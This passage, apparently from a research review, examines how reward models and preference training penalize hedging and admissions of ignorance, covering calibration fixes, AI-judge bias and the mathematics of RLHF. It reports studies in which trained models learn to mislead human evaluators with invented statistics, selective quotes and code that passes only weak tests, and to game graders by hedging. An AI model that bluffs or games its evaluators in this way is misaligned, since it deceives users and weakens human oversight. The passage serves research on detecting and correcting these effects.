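3. Average the activations of the hedged replies, average those of the plain replies, and subtract one average from the other. Both sets contain the same questions and answers, so these largely cancel out and leave the difference that hedging makes. Scaled to a length of one, this difference is the direction p.
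4. For any new reply with activations h, calculate how far h extends along p and subtract that part: h′ = h − (p·h)p.
5. Compute the score from h′ instead of h.

If the activations were only two numbers, (3, 4), and the hedging direction were (1, 0), the repaired activations would be (0, 4). In most reward models, the last step is a weighted sum, r = w·h plus a constant, so the repair subtracts (p·h)(w·p) from the score. This is the amount of hedging in the activations, p·h, multiplied by the model's weight on hedging, w·p.

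This works only if the reward model encodes hedging in roughly one direction. To check, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell hedged replies from plain ones by the model's activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.81 and 1.00. After they removed the one direction it relied on, a new classifier scored between 0.52 and 0.56. The method did not work for sycophancy, the tendency to favour replies that agree with the user, because removing the sycophancy direction reduced agreement with users who were right as well as with users who were wrong.

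After the repair, hedging a right answer barely reduced accuracy. When the reward models had recognized the answer, they still scored the plain version above the hedged one in 56–77% of cases. When they had not, they now scored the hedged version higher more than half the time in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The repaired scores therefore depend on whether the reward model recognizes the answer, which the original scores barely did.

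The repair had little effect on general accuracy, which stayed at about 70% on average on RewardBench 2. Only the OpenAssistant model lost more than 0.2 points (it lost 2.2). The repair changed which RewardBench 2 reply a model scored highest 257 times. GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty in each of these replies from 1 to 10, and the newly favoured replies averaged 3.3, compared with 2.4 for the replies they displaced. So the repair carried over modestly from a single stock phrase to ordinary text.

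However, accuracy measures only which reply scores higher, and RLHF also depends on the size of the gap. In one of the Skywork models, the average gap between preferred and rejected replies shrank from 20.2 points to 5.2. Fein and colleagues take the smaller gaps as a sign that the repair removed superficial influences on the score. But if a developer put the repaired model into an existing training run, the reward would be much weaker relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the developer would have to rebalance the two. The researchers did not train a chatbot on the repaired scores, so their work doesn't show whether doing so would make it hedge more honestly.

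Removing too much of the confidence directions can also destroy useful information. In another test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and measured how strongly each reward model's preference for higher confidence correlated with whether it had answered the question correctly itself. Fully removing the directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in the Skywork model built on Qwen 8B. In the one built on Llama, full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half as much left it at 0.35.

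Developers may also have reason to keep some penalty for hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training models to caption images. A model could game the judge by hedging everything it wrote, so the method gives each caption an allowance of hedges that grows with the caption's length, and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each hedge beyond it. Five excess hedges cut the reward by almost 40%. This penalty targets habitual hedging, whereas the unrepaired reward models penalized a single expression of doubt even when the answer was wrong.

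### Stated confidence

Models can also express doubt as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) noticed that chatbots asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 mostly gave high ratings after preference training, but had spread their ratings more widely before it. The researchers suspected that the reward models caused this change.

They tested this on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. It contains about 3,000 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair marked as better. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" after each reply. High ratings ranged from 7 to 10 and low ones from 0 to 3. An instruction before the question explained the scale.

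Without these lines, a reward model called ArmoRM scored the better reply higher in 92% of pairs. Given two copies of the same better reply, it scored the copy with high confidence above the copy with low confidence 97% of the time. With two copies of the same worse reply, it did so 87% of the time. When the better reply had low confidence and the worse reply had high confidence, ArmoRM scored the better reply higher in only 41% of pairs. Tulu 2 DPO, a chatbot whose own probabilities can serve as scores, had a milder bias, scoring the high-confidence copy higher about 60% of the time for both kinds of reply.

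RewardBench's "better" label covers more than factual accuracy, since some pairs concern chat or safety. In the experiment, high confidence raised scores for both good and bad replies, but this is only an approximate test of whether it raises scores for both correct and incorrect ones.

Leng and colleagues devised three corrections. Two are variants of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm for RLHF, and the third applies to DPO.

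**PPO-M** corrects the reward model before training the chatbot. Each preference pair yields four replies, the better and the worse one, each with high and with low confidence. Further training of the reward model then minimizes

−log σ(r(better, high) − r(better, low)) − log σ(r(worse, low) − r(worse, high))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The first term rewards high confidence on the better reply, and the second rewards low confidence on the worse one. In the reward model they corrected this way, the share of worse replies for which high confidence won fell from 94% to 38%. For better replies it fell from 97% to 64%. The model's ability to pick the better reply when no confidence was stated barely changed, at 83% before and 82% after.

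**PPO-C** leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It strips the confidence rating from the reply, obtains a score r̂ for the rest, and compares this with a running average a of recent scores. The chatbot receives

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − a)(s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 2. A reply that scores 3 earns 3.8 if the chatbot claimed 90% confidence and 2.4 if it claimed 20%. A reply that scores 1 earns 0.2 with the 90% claim and 1.6 with the 20% claim.

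**CDPO** adds the two comparisons from PPO-M to the ordinary DPO objective, so that the chatbot learns them directly.

None of these methods needs an answer key, but each relies on a stand-in for correctness. PPO-M and CDPO use the preference label, so if raters preferred a fluent but false answer, the correction teaches the model to be confident in it. PPO-C treats any reply that scores above the running average as good. That average mixes replies to many prompts, but under the Bradley-Terry formula, only score differences between replies to the same prompt are meaningful. A mediocre reply to an easy question could therefore count as good.

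Leng and colleagues measured the results with expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. A model that always claims 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30. The table shows results for two of their six test sets, GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), with the models reasoning step by step before answering.

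| Model and training | GSM8K error | GSM8K accuracy | TruthfulQA error | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, fine-tuned only | 0.437 | 54.8% | 0.444 | 41.7% |
| with ordinary PPO | 0.257 | 73.9% | 0.473 | 41.1% |
| with PPO and confidence questions | 0.255 | 74.3% | 0.554 | 40.8% |
| with PPO-M | 0.191 | 77.0% | 0.428 | 43.7% |
| with PPO-C | 0.155 | 76.4% | 0.329 | 46.8% |
| Mistral-7B with DPO | 0.418 | 57.2% | 0.325 | 60.2% |
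| with DPO on the extra pairs | 0.346 | 59.9% | 0.217 | 63.8% |
| with CDPO | 0.189 | 61.6% | 0.176 | 61.9% |

PPO-C had a lower calibration error than ordinary PPO in all 24 comparisons (two models, six test sets and two prompt styles), and PPO-M did in 23. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose in most of them, and scores on two general chat tests barely changed. CDPO was better calibrated than ordinary DPO in 11 of 12 comparisons.

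The same results give weaker evidence that ordinary PPO harms calibration. Leng and colleagues say it does, but calibration error fell in 13 of the 24 comparisons with the fine-tuned starting models, often while accuracy rose. Their prompts for ordinary PPO never asked for a confidence rating, so the reward model's bias toward high ratings could not take effect.

The run labelled "PPO and confidence questions" is the better test. It used the same training prompts as PPO-M, a quarter of which asked for a confidence rating, but kept the uncorrected reward model. Its calibration error was higher than PPO-M's in all 24 comparisons. Since the two runs differed in the reward model, this is good evidence that a chatbot acquires its reward model's bias toward confidence.

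The corrected chatbots' confidence ratings were not always better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In 7 of 12 comparisons with ordinary PPO on Llama3-8B, PPO-M reduced the chance that a right answer was rated higher than a wrong one. Some of the improvement in calibration therefore seems to come from lower confidence overall. CDPO did better, raising this chance from 53% to 72% on GSM8K. But a chatbot that rates its confidence at 2 out of 10 has still given an answer, and none of the three methods rewards "I don't know".

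### AI judges

AI judges might do better, since they can follow instructions and many know more than a small reward model. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a test called EMBER to find out. In its first part, a judge receives a question, the correct answer, and a chatbot's reply, and decides whether the reply is right, so it has no need to rely on the reply's tone. The researchers took 2,000 replies that people had already marked and added common expressions of doubt or certainty to them.

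Hedging still made some judges less likely to accept correct answers. Among correct answers written by GPT-4, GPT-4o accepted 93% of the plain ones and 74% of the hedged ones. For Llama 3 8B, the rate fell from 95% to 48%. Llama 3 70B's rate fell by only three points, and GPT-4 Turbo accepted a slightly higher share of hedged answers than plain ones. The researchers conclude that more capable judges are more consistent. The two Llama models fit that pattern, but GPT-4o was less consistent here than the older GPT-4 Turbo.

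In the second part of EMBER, the judge sees one right and one wrong reply to an instruction and must pick the right one without an answer key. GPT-4o picked correctly in 93% of pairs when neither reply was hedged and in 88% when only the right one was. Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell from 89% to 72%, and Llama 3 8B's from 77% to 47%.

Penalties of this size can reverse a ranking of models, so a developer who relies on an AI judge could pick the weaker model because of its tone. When Llama 3 70B compared replies from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o won 59% of the time. With hedges added to its replies and nothing else changed, GPT-4o won 23% of the time.

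Hedging barely affected how accurately people marked answers when they had the answer key. Nine annotators marked 100 answers in plain, confident and hedged versions, and their accuracy was 87.3% on the plain versions and 87.0% on the hedged ones. This is compatible with users reporting low satisfaction with doubtful replies, because the annotators were checking facts and weren't asked which reply they liked. The result suggests that a clear task and an answer key remove most of the penalty in people, while some AI judges still penalized hedged answers under the same conditions.

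All five judges are now old, and current ones may behave differently. A developer who uses an AI judge to produce training labels can run the EMBER comparison on it in an afternoon by adding hedges to replies of known quality and counting how many verdicts change.

EMBER covers only hedges. To study refusals, Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same Arena pairs that visitors had voted on. The study sorted replies into the same types as before and used a regression to estimate by how many percentage points each type reduced a reply's chance of winning, adjusting for length, closeness to the prompt, and the same features of the rival reply.

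| Judge | Technical refusal | Technical disclaimer | Ethical refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena visitors | −20 points | −9 | −32 |
| GPT-4o | −20 points | −6 | −12 |
| Llama 3 70B | −29 points | −12 | −23 |

Both AI judges were more lenient than visitors toward ethical refusals, GPT-4o by 20 points and Llama by 9, but neither was more lenient toward technical refusals. Visitors disliked ethical refusals more than technical ones, while the AI judges disliked technical refusals more.

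Llama's extra severity toward technical refusals is partly due to how rarely it declared ties. Visitors declared a tie in 31% of the votes involving normal replies, and Llama in 3%. Normal replies therefore won more often with Llama, which widened the gap between their win rate and that of refusals. When ties are excluded, technical refusals won at similar rates, about 26% of the time with visitors, 27% with Llama and 31% with GPT-4o. The rates for ethical refusals still differ widely, at 14% with visitors, 32% with Llama and 38% with GPT-4o.

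Pasch suggests that the judges favour ethical refusals because their developers trained them to refuse harmful requests. The study didn't test this, and Pasch had no access to information about how either judge was trained. If this explanation is right, how a judge scores a kind of refusal depends on whether its developer deliberately trained it to refuse in that way, and training a judge to admit ignorance might lead it to score admissions higher. Replacing people with either of these two judges would not have reduced the penalty for a model that said it couldn't do the task.

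As with the human votes, nobody recorded whether the rival answers were right, so some of the penalty may be deserved.

### A plain admission against an invented answer

General benchmarks for reward models don't settle whether these models penalize honest admissions of inability. RewardBench 2 includes a factuality section, which tests whether a reward model can pick out the reply without errors, and a safety section, which deals largely with harmful requests. Neither is designed to compare an honest "I don't know" with a fabrication. A high total score also doesn't show how a reward model treats doubt. The Skywork model built on Llama scored 89.4% on RewardBench 2, yet it rated direct wrong answers above hedged wrong answers at least 90% of the time. Removing its penalty on hedges changed the total by only 0.1 points.

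Some benchmarks compare abstaining with making up an answer, but for a special case in which the model has to answer from documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds passages relevant to a question and puts them into the prompt. If the passages don't contain the answer, the model should abstain. *RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) includes a set of such cases, in which abstaining or asking for more information counts as better than making something up.

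Many graders did fairly well. Two reward models with 70 billion parameters, INF-ORM and Nemotron, agreed with the benchmark's label in 85% of the abstention pairs. Among the AI judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed in 76% and GPT-4o in 73%, while GPT-4o mini was close to guessing at 52%. Abstention wasn't a particular weakness either. INF-ORM, for example, did worse on pairs that tested whether citations were accurate, agreeing with the label in 63% of them.

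These results are inconsistent with reward models penalizing every admission of inability. A likely reason is that the passages are in the prompt, so the grader can check a reply that says they don't contain the answer. It can't do this when a model answers from memory, and the document benchmarks don't show how graders score admissions in that case. An audit of it would need questions that the model can't answer, a plausible invented answer to each, and a grader that may not know the truth.

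The labels also warrant some caution because they come from ratings by four commercial AI models. Jin and colleagues dropped replies with inconsistent ratings, and the resulting preferences correlated well with human ones on the abstention pairs (0.84), but a benchmark labelled by AI judges is bound to favor graders that resemble those judges.

A grader could also do well on such pairs by favouring every refusal. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, guarded against this by using each question both with and without the passage that answers it. They gave four language models 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, with ten passages for each question. When the answering passage was included, an attempt to answer ranked above an abstention. In other versions, the researchers removed that passage and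 everything from the same part of the source, and abstention ranked above any attempt. A grader that always rewards abstention, or always rewards an answer, fails on one of the versions.

Before testing graders on the legal questions, the researchers ran 14 open chat models and several specialist reward models on ContextualJudgeBench, an existing general benchmark of the same type. Most did little better than chance overall and were weaker on abstention than on recognizing concise replies. Jin and colleagues reported much better results, but their scoring was different. Here, the chat models didn't produce a separate score, so the researchers used the probability each model assigned to a reply. Every additional word lowers that probability, which favours short replies regardless of content.

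Length also affected what the models learned. When Franzone and colleagues trained one of them, Ministral-8B, with DPO on their legal preference pairs, its accuracy on the legal benchmark rose only from 59.3% to 61.9%. In those pairs, the preferred abstentions were often shorter than the rejected, unsupported answers. The researchers then rewrote the replies so that both in each pair had similar length and structure, and training on the rewritten pairs brought accuracy to 81.8%. Adding general pairs from ContextualJudgeBench raised it to 84.9%. These figures combine abstention with three other qualities, including whether an answer is correct and complete, so they don't show how much of the gain came from abstention.

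A one-sentence abstention and a three-paragraph invented answer differ in length, detail and tone as well as honesty. A reward model trained on such pairs can get the labels right by learning length, detail or tone instead of honesty, and it will then misjudge a long, careful explanation of why a model couldn't answer.

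## How training turns a low score into a confident answer

A reward model that scores admissions of inability poorly does harm only when a developer trains a chatbot on its scores. How much the chatbot changes depends on the score gap and on how strongly the training optimizes for the score.

### From a score gap to a habit

RLHF rewards high scores and charges for drifting away from the fine-tuned starting model. Training maximizes

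average score − β × KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's choices have moved from the old one's. It is the average, over all possible replies, of the logarithm of each reply's new probability divided by its old one, weighted by how often the new model gives that reply. If nothing has changed, it is zero. The constant β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

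Suppose a chatbot has only two replies to the question about the "gremlin" hash, an admission and an invented string, and gives each half the time. Raters pick the admission in one decided comparison in four, roughly the rate for technical refusals at Chatbot Arena, which makes the score gap ln(1/3), or about −1.1 points. Give the admission a score of 0 and the string 1.1, and set β at 0.5:

| Share of admissions | Average score | KL | Score minus 0.5 × KL |
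|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 25% | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 1.09 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 0% | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The best compromise is to admit 10% of the time. Going further gains a little score and costs more in drift.

The general solution takes a few lines of calculus, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out in full. Write π₀ for a reply's old probability, π for its new one and r for its score. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one reply to another gains nothing, which requires

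r − β(log(π/π₀) + 1) + λ = 0

for every reply, where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives π = π₀ × exp(r/β) × a constant. The constant is the same for every reply to the prompt, so it cancels when one reply's probability is divided by another's:

new odds of admitting = old odds × exp(gap/β)

Here the gap is the admission's score minus the answer's. With a gap of ln(1/3), the multiplier is one third raised to the power 1/β. If the chatbot admitted inability 50% of the time before training, a β of 1 lowers that to 25%, which matches how often raters chose the admission. A β of 0.5 lowers it to 10%. At 0.1, the multiplier is one third to the tenth power, and the chatbot admits inability about once in 59,000 replies.

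Even a small penalty can be amplified this way. In Zhou and colleagues' preference data, expressions of doubt score 0.12 points lower. At a β of 0.1, that gap would cut the share of answers expressing doubt from 50% to 23%. The value of β means little by itself, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

The formula has no built-in bias against honesty. If admissions won three out of four comparisons, training with a β of 0.5 would raise their frequency from 50% to 90%. DPO has the same optimum because its training rule comes from solving this formula for the score.

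### One convincing bluff

Real chatbots can word an answer in many ways, and some bluffs score much higher than others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this problem for replies that agree with a user's mistake. Training avoids amplifying such replies only if corrections score higher on average and are also well represented among the highest-scoring replies.

The same applies to admissions. In an invented example, nine in ten of a chatbot's bluffs are clumsy and score −1, the tenth is convincing and scores 2, and an admission scores 0. The admission beats a clumsy bluff in 73% of comparisons and the convincing one in 12%, so it wins 67% overall. Yet at a β of 0.5, training cuts the rate of admissions from 50% to 15%, because the exponential gives the convincing bluff more weight than all the clumsy ones combined. Under very weak optimization, with β at 5, the rate would rise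 slightly, to 53%.

A developer could count raters' votes, conclude that they favour admissions of inability, and still end up with a chatbot that bluffs. Under strong optimization, the chatbot learns to bluff if its best bluff scores higher than its best admission.

### Why training stops short of the optimum

Real training seldom reaches the best possible balance that the formula describes, partly because developers stop after a limited number of steps. The chatbot also learns only from replies it produces, so once admissions of inability are rare, few appear in the samples and their probability changes slowly. If the chatbot never admits inability at the start, training can't reinforce admissions, even if the reward model would have scored them highly.

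The formula also assumes that training can set the probability of each reply to each prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when the network cannot represent the ideal balance, a small β pushes training toward repeating a few high-scoring outputs. The trained model can then lose most of the starting model's variety, which the penalty on drift is supposed to preserve.

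Because a chatbot uses the same parameters for every prompt, penalizing "I don't know" on questions it can answer can also discourage that reply on questions it can't. If most training prompts are questions the chatbot can answer, it may learn to avoid "I don't know" in general. The two-reply calculation leaves this out, so it can understate the damage as well as overstate it.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models the course of training, not just its endpoint, when the grader makes mistakes. If the mistakes are bad enough to favour bad answers, and training has no penalty on drift, bad answers eventually replace all the good ones. Any penalty above zero preserves a stable minority of good answers, but this minority shrinks toward zero as the penalty's weight, β, approaches zero. The 10% in the worked case is best read as a balance of this kind, which a real training run approaches but may not reach.

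### When raters miss errors

So far the score gap has been a given. Missed errors alone can produce one.

Suppose a chatbot can only guess, and the guess is right with probability p. A rater approves every right guess and catches a wrong one with probability d. The rater approves the guess with probability

p + (1 − p)(1 − d) = 1 − d(1 − p)

The first term covers right guesses, and the second covers wrong guesses that go undetected. Training favours an admission only if its reward is higher than this value.

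If a guess is right one time in five (p = 0.2), it scores 0.2 with a rater who catches every error. With a rater who catches half the errors, it scores 0.6, because out of ten such guesses, the two right ones and four of the eight wrong ones pass. A rater who approves 40% of admissions would therefore train the chatbot to admit in the first case and to guess in the second, even though the rater's attitude to honesty is the same in both. Admissions would score higher than guesses only if this rater caught more than three-quarters of the wrong guesses.

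Catching every error is not enough if raters approve only 10% of admissions of inability, because the guess still scores higher. Those raters need different instructions, or the developer needs a rule that directly sets the score for abstaining.

The calculation leaves out right answers that raters wrongly reject. Counting them would make guessing slightly less rewarding. The calculation also treats d as fixed, but a chatbot in training can lower d, and so raise its approval, by learning to write errors that raters don't catch.

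### Training that makes errors harder to catch

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens without anyone intending it, using two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In APPS, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

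Both starting models had 7 billion parameters and had gone through supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained them with PPO on three imperfect rewards. For QuALITY, they used one reward model trained on people's judgments of such arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they lacked enough human judgments, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests of their own. The reward's correlation with an evaluator's verdict was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between two evaluators.

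Finally, 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The readers had three minutes per output and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run the code. Participants earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | After | Mistaken verdicts, before | After |
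|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| QuALITY, Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators approved more outputs mainly because they missed more errors. Wen and colleagues counted approved errors only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise in missed errors. The evaluators hadn't become careless either. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tested them slightly more.

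In the formula, d fell from 0.59 to 0.35 in the first row. For a guess that is right one time in five, that raises the approval an admission must beat from 0.53 to 0.72. In the programming task, it rises from 0.44 to 0.58. So if the developer collects new votes on the chatbot's outputs, learning to bluff well makes admitting inability less worthwhile in later rounds.

The evaluators' comments help explain the change. Before training, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they were consistent and used invented statistics or selective quotations. The wrong programs became harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. One passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

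Another run suggests that the cause is the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. When the researchers rewarded true correctness, the models gave more correct answers, and evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose much less. On QuALITY, the models' arguments became unconvincing, and evaluators more often chose "I'm not sure".

Still, the experiment tested how well the models bluffed, not whether they would choose to bluff or admit failure. The task required the model to pick an answer or write a program, so "I couldn't solve this" was not a proper option. The models were also small and are now old. The study does establish that RLHF can lower d, the quantity that the value of an admission depends on.

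*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related effect. Across 2,400 scenarios and other tests, RLHF considerably increased what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, meaning statements made without regard to their truth. These include weasel words, vague qualifiers that commit the speaker to nothing, so a chatbot can sound more tentative after training without becoming more honest about what it knows.

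### Confidence before and after training

Finished chatbots often fail to admit ignorance. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that the Columbia Journalism Review ran in March 2025, in which chatbots had to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Ulmer and colleagues attribute such overconfidence partly to training for helpfulness, but a test of finished chatbots can't isolate the effect of that training.

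Comparing a model before and after training gives more direct evidence. The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, a model released in 2023. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still relies on it for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when they improve accuracy. The probabilities that base models assign to multiple-choice answers are fairly well calibrated. The same paper attributes part of the later harm to the chat format, because tuned models assign more confidence to an answer presented as their own than to the same answer presented as the user's.

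Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, repeated the comparison with newer models and open-ended questions. They put 22,267 factual questions, many about obscure subjects, to five base models and the developers' chat versions of those models. They measured a model's confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the answer's tokens, and counted an answer as confident at 0.95 or above.

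| Model | Confident errors, base | Chat version | Share of confident answers that were wrong, base | Chat version | Calibration error, base | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% | 0.017 | 0.264 |
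| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% | 0.066 | 0.371 |

Huang and colleagues stress that confident errors increased by a factor of 10 to 35. But confident right answers also became more common, so the share of confident answers that were wrong is a fairer measure. That share rose by a factor of three to ten, which is still a serious problem for anyone who uses a model's probabilities to decide when it should abstain. Asking again often doesn't help. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to the questions that had produced confident errors, the chat versions repeated the same false answer in 68.4% of cases.

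The cause is harder to establish. The researchers also gave three chat models the plain prompts they had used for the base models, without conversation markers. An earlier LLaMA model made 18 confident errors in its base version and 637 in its chat version, but the chat version made only 108 with plain prompts. Across the three models, between 15% and 51% of the increase remained without the chat format. The researchers conclude that changes to the models' parameters account for most of the effect, which these results don't seem to support. Training probably explains much of the part that disappeared as well, but through the chat format, which a base model hasn't learned to treat as a conversation.

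These chat versions had also gone through supervised fine-tuning and sometimes other stages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. Huang and colleagues examined the stages separately in one series of LLaMA-based models. Supervised fine-tuning narrowed the range of words the model might choose next, and preference training then widened the top choice's lead over the others.

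They also trained Mistral-7B with a version of DPO that limits how far this lead can grow when the model is uncertain. When trained over several passes through the data, the model made up to 35.3% fewer confident errors than with standard DPO. Because the change was to the objective, this is good evidence that DPO can add to overconfidence. But the limit had no effect during ordinary training on well-supported answers, so the benefit is specific to prolonged training.

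High token probability also doesn't imply confident wording, since a chatbot can assign 97% to every token of "I think it's Lima". The study shows that training damaged a signal the model could have used to decide when to abstain. That damage would matter even if raters had no effect on how often the model admits ignorance.

### Isolating the preference stage

Tülu 3, a family of openly published models, allows a cleaner comparison because its developers released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each training stage. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested these checkpoints on questions from 20 datasets. Many of the questions have no definite answer. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The table shows how often the models abstained when they should have, averaged over the datasets.

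| Model size | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 44% | 43% | 53% |
| 70 billion parameters | 49% | 57% | 67% |

Preference training raised abstention by ten points in both model sizes. Accuracy on the answerable questions also rose by nine points in both, so the models had not simply become reluctant to answer. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that preference training always suppresses admissions of inability.

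But the benchmark's definition of abstention is much wider than "I don't know". It includes asking for missing details, correcting a false premise, giving several points of view and adding strong caveats. An AI judge decided which replies qualified, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. DPO may have taught the models to discuss a flawed question at greater length without making them more likely to admit that they couldn't recall a fact.

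The missed-error formula may partly explain why this result differs from the one on obscure facts. Anyone can see that the dog's weight is missing, so a rater will catch an invented dose, but few raters will catch a wrong birthplace for a minor politician. If so, preference training should encourage abstention where a bluff is obvious and discourage it where a bluff is plausible. This doesn't fully fit the results for Tülu, whose training as a whole lowered abstention on questions with missing context, where a bluff should be easy to spot. The sharp drop came during supervised fine-tuning, and Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few such questions.

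Two other comparisons found that DPO made models less candid about their errors. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model checked its own reasoning. It flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO and 44.7% or 46.3% afterward, depending on the training data. The paper suggests that training on pairs in which the preferred answer is always marked as correct may teach confidence that carries over to other questions. Accuracy also rose, so another possibility is that DPO removed the easy errors and left those that are harder to recognize.

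*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while the other two made calibration worse. The design of the DPO pairs may be part of the reason. For mathematics and trivia questions, the preferred reply was the correct answer, and the rejected one was an empty string that represented a complete failure to answer. No pair on those questions compared a right answer with a wrong one. Any answer resembles the preferred replies more than an empty string does, so training on these pairs probably discourages abstention and makes the model more confident in whatever it writes.

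DPO raised abstention in one of these studies and reduced candour in the others, so the direction of the effect depends at least as much on the preference pairs as on the algorithm.

### Honesty about known facts

The evidence in favour of preference training includes a test of whether models state outright falsehoods. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, had models play a guide to tourists picking mushrooms. The prompt gave the value of each colour and pattern, such as +2 for red and 0 for spots. A tourist would choose one of three mushrooms, and the guide could state the value of one feature. A false statement could still help the tourist. For example, saying that spots are worth +2 might steer the tourist to the best mushroom, a red one with spots.

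The share of true statements was higher in chat models than in their base versions, rising from 41% to 59% for Llama 2 70B and from 63% to 91% for Mixtral. The share of helpful statements also rose, from 51% to 74% for Llama 2 70B and from 61% to 72% for Mixtral, so the gain in helpfulness did not require a loss of honesty.

A second experiment tests something closer to abstention. The guide received a ready-made statement and had to say it or stay silent. The base version of Mixtral said 75% of the statements, and only 30% of those were true. The chat version said 43%, of which 76% were true. Llama 2's base model always spoke and its chat version always stayed silent, so neither version's choice depended on the statement.

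Part of the difference may come from the prompts. Liu and colleagues ended the base models' prompts with an unfinished answer to get usable replies. For Mixtral this was "Answer: I would", which may have made the model more likely to speak. They could still interpret only 43% of the Mixtral base model's replies. Base models are also poor at following instructions, and the chat versions had gone through supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, so better instruction-following could explain much of the gain.

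The gain was also fragile. When the researchers asked the chat version of Mixtral to reason before choosing a statement, its share of true statements fell from 91% to 57%. In one case it worked out which mushroom was best and then recommended it by stating a false value.

In every version of the game, the model was given the facts. The experiment therefore shows that training can make a model less likely to state something it has been told is false, but not what the same training does when the model lacks the answer.

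### A default "can't answer" response

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied that case in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which examines the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using "features", units that each tend to respond to one recognizable concept, such as basketball or an unfamiliar name. They then traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others, and tested the result by changing features in the original model.

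The researchers began with a made-up person. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a chat, the model continued with pickleball. When asked in a chat which sport he plays, it apologized and replied that it could find no record of him. The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Other features that respond to almost any chat prompt activate this group, so the model declines by default in a conversation. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the effect.

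When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for his name activated others that represent a known person or a known answer. These suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball". To check this, the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin. The model stopped apologizing and named seemingly random sports, including chess.

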